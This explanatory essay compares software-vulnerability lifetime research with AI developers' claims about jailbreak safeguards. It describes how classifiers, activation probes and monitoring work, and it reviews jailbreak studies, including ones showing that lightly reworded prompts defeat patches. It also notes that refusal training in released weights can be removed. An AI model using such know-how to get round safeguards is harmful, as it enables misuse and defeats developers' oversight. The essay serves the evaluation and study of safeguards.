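# What research on software vulnerability lifetimes implies for claims about AI model safeguards

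## What developers claim for their safeguards, and the security terms needed to test the claims

Companies that release large AI models add safeguards to make it hard for people to use the models to plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. Before a release, they ask people to try to break the safeguards (known as red-teaming) and publish the results, often as a count of hours spent testing. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bug bounty (a standing offer of payment for reported flaws) had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

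The thousand hours of attacks before launch directly show very little about the months after release, when many more people can try, with no deadline, and can learn from each other. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether it meets that goal depends on how long a flaw stays hidden and how long it lasts once somebody has found it. A count of failed attacks is relevant to both durations but doesn't measure them.

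For about two decades, software security researchers have measured how long flaws in programs survive, how often separate people find the same flaw, what working attacks sell for, and how fast software makers fix the flaws. Whether these measures apply to an AI model depends first on some basic facts, starting with what its safeguards do.

### How the safeguards act on a harmful request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's own computers, to write ransomware.

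The first safeguard, refusal training, is built into the model itself. The developer rewards the model for declining requests of this kind and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it is likely to refuse them. No separate component checks the request. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of ransomware, which is why an oddly worded request can sometimes get an answer when a plain one would not.

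The share of attacks that refusal training stops depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by its own training, blocked 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Because the two sets of prompts are different and both are deliberately hard, these figures cannot be used to rank the companies or to estimate refusal rates in ordinary traffic.

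Safety classifiers are separate systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. In the 2025 design, an input classifier checked the request and an output classifier checked the reply. Anthropic built them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude generated many artificial requests and answers for every category. Anthropic translated some into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. It also added harmless queries to the training data so that the classifiers would not block too much. The classifiers reduced the share of synthetic jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

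Checking requests and replies separately can miss harmful exchanges, because a reply can look harmless until it is read alongside the request. The later design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore uses one classifier to judge both together. In human red-teaming, this cut successful attempts by more than half, but it also increased computation by 50%. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a first stage that screens all traffic with a probe on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network already computes while producing text. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which uses more computation. The full system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

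According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the model's cyber safeguards work in the same two stages. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user asking for ransomware would next face that model's own refusal training.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the threshold with a "safety margin". The company tunes the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold still gains little of use. The margin causes more false alarms for legitimate users.

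Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, often after the fact. It can distinguish someone who triggers the classifiers fifty times in an afternoon from someone who triggers them once. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk. Offline monitoring will usually come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can shorten the time someone has to get more.

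Access limits determine who may use which version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos through a verification program. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. An attacker who gains access to a vetted organisation's account bypasses these limits without a jailbreak.

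### Vulnerabilities, exploits and jailbreaks

A small example helps explain the security terms. An online shop shows each customer a receipt at a web address that ends in the order number. The programmer forgot to make the page check that whoever requests a receipt also placed the order. Anyone who changes the last digit can therefore see a stranger's name and home address.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability, such as a short script that runs through every order number and saves the addresses. Until the shop learns of the missing check, the vulnerability is a zero-day, so named because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the shop finds out, a programmer adds the check, which removes that flaw.

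A jailbreak is more like an exploit script than like the missing check that the script takes advantage of. It is a procedure that works, and the person who found it may not know which property of the model makes it work. This makes flaws hard to count, since two quite different prompts may succeed because of the same weakness, and nobody can open the code to see whether they do.

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get no further than the safety margin or borderline material, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of it. Each test sets its own threshold for "universal". In the bounty for Anthropic's first classifiers, a single jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions; the public demonstration that followed in February 2025 used eight. Researchers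 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used a different list when they examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes their universal jailbreak as one that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had provided. Readers therefore need the list of questions to understand what attackers failed to do when a developer reports "no universal jailbreak".

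### The parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a developer's statement of how well a safeguard resists attack, together with the evidence offered for it. To test one against later events, a reader needs to know which version of the system the attackers faced, who they were, how much effort they put in, what counted as success, what they achieved, and how long the developer means the result to hold. The table lists these parts for three claims from 2026. The third comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the same Astra model.

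| Part of the claim | Fable 5 bug bounty (Anthropic, June) | Fable 5.1 outside test (Anthropic, September) | GPT-6 Astra multi-turn test (OpenAI, September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Fable 5's classifiers before launch | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards | The model alone, without production classifiers |
| Attackers | Bounty participants | Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing firm | Automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies |
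| Effort | Over 1,000 hours | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | A budget of *n* attempts |
| Success for the attacker | A universal jailbreak | A working exploit in a sandboxed task, or a universal jailbreak | Unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts |
| Result | None found | No exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak | More robust than earlier models |
| Period | None stated | None stated | None stated |

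The system version affects what a test result shows. OpenAI explains that its jailbreak tests target the main model directly and so measure only one layer of its defences. The scores are not evidence about the classifiers, so a poor score would not show that the live product is weak. The live product also changes. Anthropic added a retrained classifier to Fable 5 before restoring access on July 1, three weeks after the launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a change in August, meant to reduce false positives, cut biology blocks by about 85%. By September, the June claim therefore rested on a test of a different system.

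The number of hours spent attacking a model means little without knowing who the attackers were. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than a thousand hours, yet Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". The institute's experts did find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, in a test that Digital Today reported took about six hours. An hour of a specialist's time evidently achieves more than an hour of a casual participant's. The effort specialists need also varies between models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute had also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

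The result of a safeguard test can depend on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits, and that the other ten relied on requests that the policy also permits when each is taken individually. In four of those ten sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic did not count these four because it expects weaker models to manage something comparable unaided, which is a fair reason. A reader who cares mainly about whether the attacker obtained a working exploit might still want the headline result to include them.

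What the safeguards block changes from one release to the next. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, while Fable 5 at launch blocked much of this work. The same output can therefore count as a jailbreak of Fable 5 but as permitted use of Fable 5.1.

The definition should also account for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's multi-turn test, a model passes at a budget of *n* only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks, which is much harder than doing well on average. Suppose a model gives unsafe help in 1% of attacks and, for simplicity, that the attacks are independent. Its chance of getting through 100 attacks without giving unsafe help is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it will usually fail at least once even though it refuses 99% of attacks.

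Only the period remains, and its row in the table is empty. Developers come closest to stating one when they qualify a finding with a time phrase. Anthropic wrote that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on long tasks "so far". Its redeployment post used the phrase "at the time of writing", and the company wrote of its newer classifiers that no red-teamer had "yet" discovered one. With these phrases, the developer dates the finding but makes no commitment about the following month.

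Developers have decent reasons for not predicting how well their safeguards will hold up. They expect to alter their systems, and Anthropic warned users that its cyber classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience. Nobody can know what techniques attackers will invent. But without a prediction, no later event can contradict the claim. If somebody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 the morning after its launch, the sentence about a thousand hours would still have been true.

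### Where software flaws and jailbreaks differ

Measures from software security could supply the missing time period, or at least a way to estimate it. Researchers developed these measures for software, though, so each comparison with AI safeguards has to account for the following differences.

The shop's missing check is a defect at a definite place in the code, and the same altered address brings up the same stranger's receipt every time. A jailbreak instead exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, and because the model's outputs vary, the same prompt can succeed on the first try and fail on the second. The effectiveness of a repair is also measured as a rate. For example, the classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026 against one reported technique blocks it in over 99% of cases.

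**Hosted models.** A developer that hosts its model can change the safeguards for every user at once, as a shop can with its website. The maker of a phone's operating system or an office router has to wait for owners to install an update.

**Released weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. The copies run on other people's machines, where the developer can't monitor them or apply the classifiers on its own servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has a copy can undo it with further training.

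## How long software vulnerabilities survive

Robustness claims leave out duration, which software security research has measured. According to two widely cited figures, secretly held exploits last 6.9 years on average, and vulnerabilities in open-source programs last about four. The figures measure different periods in a flaw's life and come from different kinds of flaw, so they are not estimates of the same quantity.

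### Two ways to time a flaw

In the earlier example, an online shop's receipt page never checks who is asking. Suppose a programmer wrote the page in 2015, a thief noticed the missing check in 2019 and told nobody, and a customer wrote about it publicly in 2022. The shop repaired it the same day. The flaw lasted seven years from introduction to repair, and three years passed between its first private discovery and its public disclosure.

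The seven years are how long the flaw existed, and the three years are how long the thief could use it to collect strangers' addresses before anyone else noticed. A software maker deciding how long to support an old version needs to know how long flaws exist, and an intelligence agency deciding whether to rely on a secret exploit needs to know how long it will be before someone else finds the flaw.

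It is hard to date either the introduction of a flaw or its private discovery. Developers don't record when they introduce a flaw by accident, so researchers have to reconstruct the date from the history of the code. Somebody may well have recorded the date of a private discovery, but the people who keep such records rarely show them to outsiders.

### Flaws that are still secret when the study ends

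When any study of secret flaws ends, some of the flaws will still be secret, so the researcher doesn't know how long they will stay that way. Statisticians call this gap in the data censoring. It also occurs in medical research whenever a patient outlives a trial.

Five imaginary flaws illustrate the problem. A group privately finds A, B, C, D and E on different dates, and a researcher checks all five on the day the study ends. Outsiders disclosed A one year after the group found it, C after three years and D after five. B is still secret after two years, and E after eight.

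The average of the three finished lifetimes is three years. This is too low because it leaves out E, which has already lasted longer than any of them. Counting B and E as if they had ended on the closing day raises the average to 3.8 years, which is still too low because both will continue past that day for an unknown time.

The usual remedy, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, counts each flaw for as long as it was under observation. The researcher goes through the disclosures in order of the flaw's age when it was disclosed. At each of these ages, the researcher calculates what share of the flaws still secret and under observation just beforehand stayed secret, then multiplies a running estimate of survival by that share.

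| Years since private discovery | What happens | Flaws under observation just before | Share that gets through | Estimated share still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders disclose A | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 | Observation of B ends | 4 | – | 80% |
| 3 | Outsiders disclose C | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 5 | Outsiders disclose D | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 8 | Observation of E ends | 1 | – | 27% |

B counts as a survivor at one year and then drops out without counting as a disclosure. If *n* flaws are under observation at some age and outsiders disclose *d* of them, the running total is multiplied by (1 − *d*/*n*). Plotting the last column against age gives a survival curve that descends in steps. The median lifetime is the age at which the curve first drops to half or below, which is five years here.

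The method assumes that outsiders are as likely to find the flaws the group stopped tracking as the ones it kept tracking. If the group stopped tracking flaws when outsiders were close to finding them, the curve would overstate how long flaws survive.

The mean lifetime is harder to estimate than the median. It equals the area under the survival curve, and this curve never reaches zero because nobody knows when, or whether, E will come to light. The researcher has to assume a shape for the missing part, and the simplest is an exponential curve. This assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that a surviving flaw always has the same chance of coming to light per unit of time. The five flaws were observed for a total of 19 years, and three were disclosed. The estimated hazard rate is therefore 3/19, or about 16% a year, and the estimated mean lifetime is 19/3, or about 6.3 years, which is more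 than twice the obvious average.

If the hazard rate is constant, a flaw's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay secret. A flaw that has stayed secret for eight years is exactly as likely to become public in the next year as one found yesterday.

### Inside a private stockpile

The 6.9-year figure comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND. It analysed the records of a vulnerability research group, given the cover name BUSBY, that builds exploits for a living. Some of the group's researchers had worked for nation-states, and nation-states use many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. The study measured an exploit's life from when the group first judged a vulnerability worth developing to when outsiders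 made the vulnerability public.

Ablon and Bogart could use 127 exploits for the survival analysis, and roughly half of these were still secret when data collection stopped in March 2016. The Kaplan-Meier curve gave a median life of 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than about 9.5. Since the curve stopped well short of zero, Ablon and Bogart fitted an exponential curve to get the mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. That interval describes uncertainty about the mean, but their summary also presents it as the likely life of any given exploit, which can't be right if half of all exploits last less than 1.51 years or more than 9.5.

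Under the fitted exponential curve, which has a mean of 6.9 years, half of the exploits die within 4.8 years and three quarters within 9.6, both close to the observed figures. But the curve has the first quarter dying within about two years, whereas the observed figure was 1.51 years. New exploits were at more risk than a constant hazard rate implies, so someone who has just acquired one should probably give more weight to the 1.51-year figure than to the 6.9-year mean.

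Building an exploit took little time by comparison. Among the 159 exploits with usable dates, the median time from discovery of the vulnerability to a fully working exploit was 22 days. The group finished 71% within a month. Only 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. These figures count calendar days, including periods when a researcher had put the work aside.

The 6.9-year figure depends heavily on when a vulnerability counts as dead. Ablon and Bogart left out 21 exploits whose vulnerabilities disappeared when developers rewrote the code for other reasons, without anyone noticing a security problem. But the exploit builders they interviewed said that most of their exploits stop working this way, and that independent discovery is less common. One team preferred its vulnerabilities to disappear this way after 18 months so that it could sell customers new ones. The time an exploit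 works against the current version of a program may therefore be much shorter than 6.9 years.

Other exclusions affect the average lifetime in different ways. Leaving out thirteen exploits for products that their makers had abandoned shortens it, because those flaws will never be repaired. The group had itself disclosed eight more, sometimes because it realised that somebody else was about to find them, so leaving those out lengthens the average.

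There is also the question of whom the result describes. It comes from a single group of highly skilled people who chose flaws for their usefulness in attacks, and Ablon and Bogart warn against generalising to data of a different kind. Some of the "living" vulnerabilities may not have been secret at all, since a software maker can repair a flaw quietly and a rival group can find it and say nothing. (The 5.7% a year that RAND gives for discovery by outsiders is a separate calculation from the same records.)

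Ablon and Bogart also tested whether a vulnerability's type, its platform, the kind of exploit, or public access to the source code predicted a long life. None made a statistically significant difference, and the survival curves for open and closed code were nearly identical. But with so few deaths to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Dating flaws from the history of the code

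Researchers can measure the time from a vulnerability's introduction to its repair from public records alone if a project publishes the full history of its code. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 such projects, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, a cryptography library used by millions of websites. They matched 5,914 vulnerabilities listed in a public database to the code changes that fixed them.

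Each repair identifies the faulty lines of code, and a standard programming tool shows when each line was last changed. These dates often differ, so Alexopoulos and colleagues averaged them, weighting each earlier change by the number of faulty lines traced to it. If three lines were last changed in 2012 and one in 2016, they would estimate that the flaw dates from 2013.

The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers and other researchers had already traced. The estimated average lifetime was 117 days too long. Errors in individual estimates had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the method is almost useless for a single vulnerability. When a hundred estimates are averaged, the errors largely cancel, and the average is accurate to within about six months.

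The average vulnerability had been in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years, when developers repaired it. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and seven for OpenSSL. Tcpdump had the longest, at 8.7 years. When Alexopoulos and colleagues looked within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone, they found that no type of flaw lasted longer than the others. Some types seemed to last longer across all the projects because they are more common in projects where every type lasts longer.

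The four-year figure runs from a flaw's introduction to its repair, so it should be longer than RAND's 6.9 years, which start only when someone discovers the flaw. It is shorter partly because Alexopoulos and colleagues counted only flaws that had been found and repaired by 2020. This is like averaging A, C and D in the five-flaw example and leaving out E. RAND's estimate allows for the surviving flaws. BUSBY's specialists probably also held flaws that were harder to find than the typical database entry.

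Counting only repaired flaws can also make a program look worse when the search for flaws improves. Suppose a project repairs ten flaws a year, each one year old. A new tool then finds five more that are 13 years old, and the project repairs those too. The average age of the repaired flaws rises from one year to five, although the program is safer than before.

Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely in about 2016. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of vulnerabilities to rise as fuzzers found old flaws, and then to fall as they caught new ones early. In Linux, neither happened. The memory errors that fuzzers are best at finding followed the same trend as all other flaws.

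The history of Linux's USB drivers suggests why. In 2017, a researcher reported a batch of flaws in them found with a fuzzer, and in 2019 reported another batch. A different team then built a new fuzzer and found more flaws in versions that had already been extensively fuzzed. Two of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin were in these drivers, each for more than 13 years. If every new technique exposes more old flaws, the expected fall in lifetimes will keep getting delayed.

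Another possible explanation is that the data left out most of fuzzing's successes. Fuzzing had led to repairs of more than 3,000 Linux bugs, but most of them never received an entry in the vulnerability database, often because developers fixed them before the next release. Including them would have shortened the average lifetime. The result is therefore poor evidence that fuzzers don't work, though it does show that having been fuzzed is a weak guarantee of a program's security.

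### Whether software gets safer with age

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that the evidence showed software getting safer as people find and remove its flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws, the rate of discovery should fall as they are removed. A standard model from reliability engineering gives the expected rate as *Nb*e^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of flaws at the start, *b* is the hazard rate for each flaw and *t* is time. With 100 flaws and a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the expected rate falls from 50 discoveries a year to about 18 after two years and 7 after four. Rescorla looked for such a decline within individual releases of software and could not rule out that the rate was constant over long periods.

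A constant rate would mean that the supply of flaws is effectively endless. Fixing one flaw would then barely reduce what attackers can find, while announcing it would reveal it to every attacker, and many users would be slow to install the fix. Rescorla calculated that disclosure reduces the expected damage only if *p*(C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub, where *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw, C_priv is the damage done while only a few attackers know of it, and C_pub is the damage done after it becomes public. If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, *p* has to exceed 80%.

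A failure to detect a decline is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Rescorla acknowledged that the data were heavily censored, since they omitted any flaw still undiscovered when the study period ended.

In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached the more hopeful conclusion that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, was becoming more secure with age. They had seven years of data. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of Firefox. They counted 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, and divided the number present in each release by its lines of code.

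This density fell over time in both programs, and in OpenBSD it fell with almost every release. The density in newly written code swung up and down between releases, with no downward trend. So the programs improved because people kept removing flaws from inherited code, not because programmers had learned to write safer code. Shi and colleagues take this as a reason to keep searching for flaws.

However, the decline is partly an illusion, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases. Suppose every release contained 100 flaws and each flaw had a hazard rate of 15% a year. People would know of about 95 flaws in a release after 20 years of searching but only 14 after one year, so a new release would look far cleaner than it was. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about the last few releases. The distortion is much weaker among older releases, since people would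 already have found 78 of the 100 flaws after ten years. The steady fall across OpenBSD's early releases is therefore better evidence of real improvement than the low density of flaws in its latest ones.

Estimates of how long Firefox vulnerabilities survive depend heavily on the method. Shi and colleagues found a median lifetime of 308 days, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 1,082. Shi and colleagues measured from the first public release containing the flaw, with no start date earlier than 2011. When a fix pointed to several possible dates, they used the latest. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a similar latest-date rule on flaws with a known origin and found that it underestimated lifetimes by almost a year on average.

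The data from Alexopoulos and colleagues are mixed on whether software is becoming more secure. Across all 11 projects, the average age of repaired flaws rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers add flaws about as fast as they remove them than that they are clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones. Clearing a backlog should have shifted the mix of ages toward the old, but its shape stayed the same. The repaired flaws were also younger than the surrounding code, and in some projects the gap was widening. This could be because the oldest code is gradually becoming sound or because it gets less attention, although Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that people search old and very old code so differently.

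### The honeymoon after a release

All of this concerns programs that people have had years to study. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, by Clark, Frei and colleagues, looked at new software, covering 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 431 releases, or 62%, the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability took longer to appear after release than the second took to follow it. The paper calls this the honeymoon effect. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days. Ordinary bug reports follow a different pattern and peak soon after a release, when the easiest flaws are still there to find.

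If discoveries came at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one in half of all releases, and in fewer than half if the easy flaws were found first. Compared with 50%, 62% is a real effect but not a huge one. It also varied from year to year, and was 71% in 2002 but 49% in 2004. The 700 releases are not independent tests, because successive versions of a program share much of their code and often the same flaws.

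Clark and colleagues explain the honeymoon by familiarity. Attackers need time to learn how a new program works, and once they have found one vulnerability, they find the next more quickly. Releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons than releases built on new code, which supports this explanation because attackers already knew the old code. Programmers often assume the opposite, that code is safer after years in service. In OpenBSD, code from the original release accounted for 62% of the vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter counted over seven and a half years.

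Open-source releases had a median honeymoon (the time from release to the first discovered vulnerability) of 115 days, compared with 98 for closed-source releases, even though anyone could read the open-source code from the first day. It is therefore normal for no one to find a vulnerability in a program's first three months, even if it has many.

### What happens when the searchers change

A vulnerability's hazard rate depends as much on the people searching for it as on the flaw itself. Ablon and Bogart concede that some of their long-lived vulnerabilities may have survived only because nobody was looking for them any more. Attention can also return suddenly. The researchers they interviewed said that publishing one flaw draws many people to the same code. A hint that a library contains a bug can be enough for an experienced exploit developer to find it. This attention may cut a flaw's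 remaining life from years to days, even though the flaw is no easier to exploit than before.

These four sets of lifetime data all predate the use of AI models to search for vulnerabilities. The honeymoon data end in January 2008, RAND's in March 2016, and the data from the two code-history studies in 2020. By September 2026, any user of Claude Fable 5.1 could use it to search for vulnerabilities.

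A reasonable first guess is that AI models will have the effect Alexopoulos and colleagues expected of fuzzers. The average age of repaired flaws should rise at first, as the models find old flaws, and fall later if developers run the models on new code before releasing it. Linux's USB drivers are a reason to expect a long first phase, because each new fuzzer found flaws there that the previous one had missed, and each stronger model may do the same. A run of discoveries of decade-old flaws would then be a sign of better searching rather than more careless programming.

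Better tools could sharply shorten the life of a secret exploit. Suppose that they multiply the hazard rate by ten, and that RAND's exponential curve held until then. The exploit's expected remaining life would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months, whether its owner had acquired it last week or ten years ago. Ten years without discovery would have given the owner no warning, because they reflected only what earlier searchers could do. Similarly, a long period with no reported break of a developer's safeguard shows only that the people who attacked it either failed or did not report their success. It is weak evidence about what somebody with better tools would find.

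## How long jailbreaks keep working

A software vulnerability's lifetime has a fairly clear end, because somebody repairs the code or announces the flaw. A jailbreak's end can be harder to identify, because the same prompt may work nine times in ten one month and four times in ten the next, fail on the developer's next model, and work again on the one after that. Measuring how long a jailbreak lasted therefore requires deciding what counts as the same jailbreak and what counts as its end.

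### One record, several lifetimes

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model and a researcher retests it for two years. At each retest, the researcher runs the original wording and twenty reworded versions many times each.

| Weeks since discovery | System tested | Success rate, original wording | Success rate, best rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model A | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | Model A with a retrained classifier | 40% | 80% |
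| 26 | Model B | 5% | 60% |
| 52 | Model C | 30% | 75% |
| 104 | Model D | 20% | 55% |

This jailbreak lasted four weeks at most if it counts as alive only while its original wording works at least half the time. With a threshold of 10%, it survived the retrained classifier and lasted up to 26 weeks. But the original wording worked again on Model C, so a researcher who treats Model B as an interruption would call the jailbreak alive after two years. A researcher who counts any rewording as the same jailbreak would also call it alive after two years, even at the 50% threshold, unless they had decided that its life ended when Model A was replaced.

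How to measure a jailbreak's lifetime depends on what the measurement is for. A developer checking whether a classifier update blocked a reported prompt needs to test the original wording. Someone estimating the danger from attackers should allow for rewording, which takes little effort. The success rate at which a jailbreak counts as working depends partly on account monitoring. At a 10% success rate, an attacker needs about ten attempts on average, which is a small obstacle unless the developer suspends accounts after a few failures.

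A researcher could also count a whole technique, such as role-play, as one jailbreak. Thousands of differently worded prompts may use it, and the researcher would have to show that none of them works to show that the technique no longer works.

Random variation in the model's answers complicates all these choices. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for jailbreak prompts run ten times each. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, so a single retest of such a prompt is close to useless. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a prompt's success rate has fallen below 10%, since a prompt that works exactly 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

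The method of judging success can matter just as much. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, compared automatic judges with human labels on 640 responses. Searching for stock phrases matched the human labels 76% of the time, asking a model for a single verdict matched them 67% of the time, and asking a model three separate questions about each response matched them 95% of the time. A researcher who changed judges between two retests could therefore record that a jailbreak had stopped working when it had not. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) adds that researchers often build a judge and the data for testing it together, so both may share assumptions about what counts as success.

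### Old prompts on new versions of GPT

The best-known retest comes from the first year of ChatGPT. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites, and grouped them into 131 families based on how similar their wording was. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and ran these 55 prompts on three snapshots, or dated versions, of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asked every question five times.

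On average, the 55 prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 snapshot and 67% on the June snapshot, but only 10% on the November snapshot. On that last snapshot, 39 of them (about 71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. The average for 129 prompts from smaller families also fell, from 64% in March to 16% in November, although three of them still worked more than 80% of the time.

Most of the prompts therefore stopped working with a single release. A prompt written in January could have worked for ten months before the November snapshot, and an equally strong one written in October for only a few weeks. An average lifetime calculated from these prompts would mainly reflect how long before the release people had written them. A constant hazard rate fits software exploits fairly well, but it fits this pattern poorly, because almost no prompts failed between March and June and most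 then failed together.

When Shen and colleagues asked forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt, each of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots answered about 41% of them, so the November snapshot had not become more reluctant to answer them in general. (Many were requests for things like legal or financial advice.) But by November, adding a jailbreak prompt made an answer much less likely. The model even refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came with one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

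If so, rewording easily defeated it. When Shen and colleagues changed about a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the highest success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Beating a prompt's original success rate typically took fewer than ten rewordings. So although most of the exact prompts had stopped working, reworded versions of many of them still worked.

Shen and colleagues also report that the earliest of their five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. Time online is sometimes the only duration available for a jailbreak, but it measures how long a prompt circulated, and people can stop sharing a prompt that works or keep sharing one that doesn't. The family containing the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, for instance, stopped spreading in October 2023, before OpenAI released the model snapshot on which most of the tested prompts failed.

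When a jailbreak stops working also depends on which version of the model people are using. Many customers request a model by a general name, and OpenAI decides which snapshot they get. Chu and colleagues retested jailbreaks every two weeks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the models' general names. Until February 16, 2024, the general name for GPT-3.5 pointed to the June 2023 snapshot. A prompt that failed on the November snapshot could therefore have kept working for three more months for anyone using the general name.

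When OpenAI switched the name to a newer snapshot that day, all but one of the attack methods succeeded less often, and the human-written prompts largely stopped working. The GPT-4 name kept pointing to the same version, and its results barely changed. Since the prompts were the same age on both services, this is good evidence that replacing the model made them stop working.

Three automated methods stayed fairly stable on GPT-3.5 through the switch. Each generates its own prompts for every question, so it may have lasted because it keeps producing new wording that works. If so, a developer could block every prompt the method has produced without stopping it from working.

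### Classifiers that go out of date

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested an unchanged safeguard against changing attacks, whereas the earlier tests used the same attacks on a changing model. The researchers assembled about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023, and trained the safeguard, a classifier, on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

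Piet and colleagues then retrained the classifier every week on new requests, using its own earlier predictions as labels so nobody had to label the new data by hand. With the threshold set to flag one harmless request in a thousand, this retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the classifier's own labels worked as well as retraining on correct ones, probably because the attacks changed slowly enough for the classifier to recognise most new ones as variants of old ones.

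The slow change results partly from how Piet and colleagues built the data. They drew about 3,000 of the attempts at random from only 76 distinct prompts posted on a jailbreak-sharing website, using the site's votes to simulate which prompts users would have chosen each day. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier. Real attackers find out quickly when a classifier blocks them, so they would probably make it go out of date faster.

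The 5.5% figure describes the classifier's lifetime and does not directly measure how long any one jailbreak works. It still matters for robustness claims, because a developer that tests its classifier before launch and then does not update it can expect the result to overstate its robustness within months. Regular retraining may slow the classifier's decline.

### What 0DIN's counts can and cannot show

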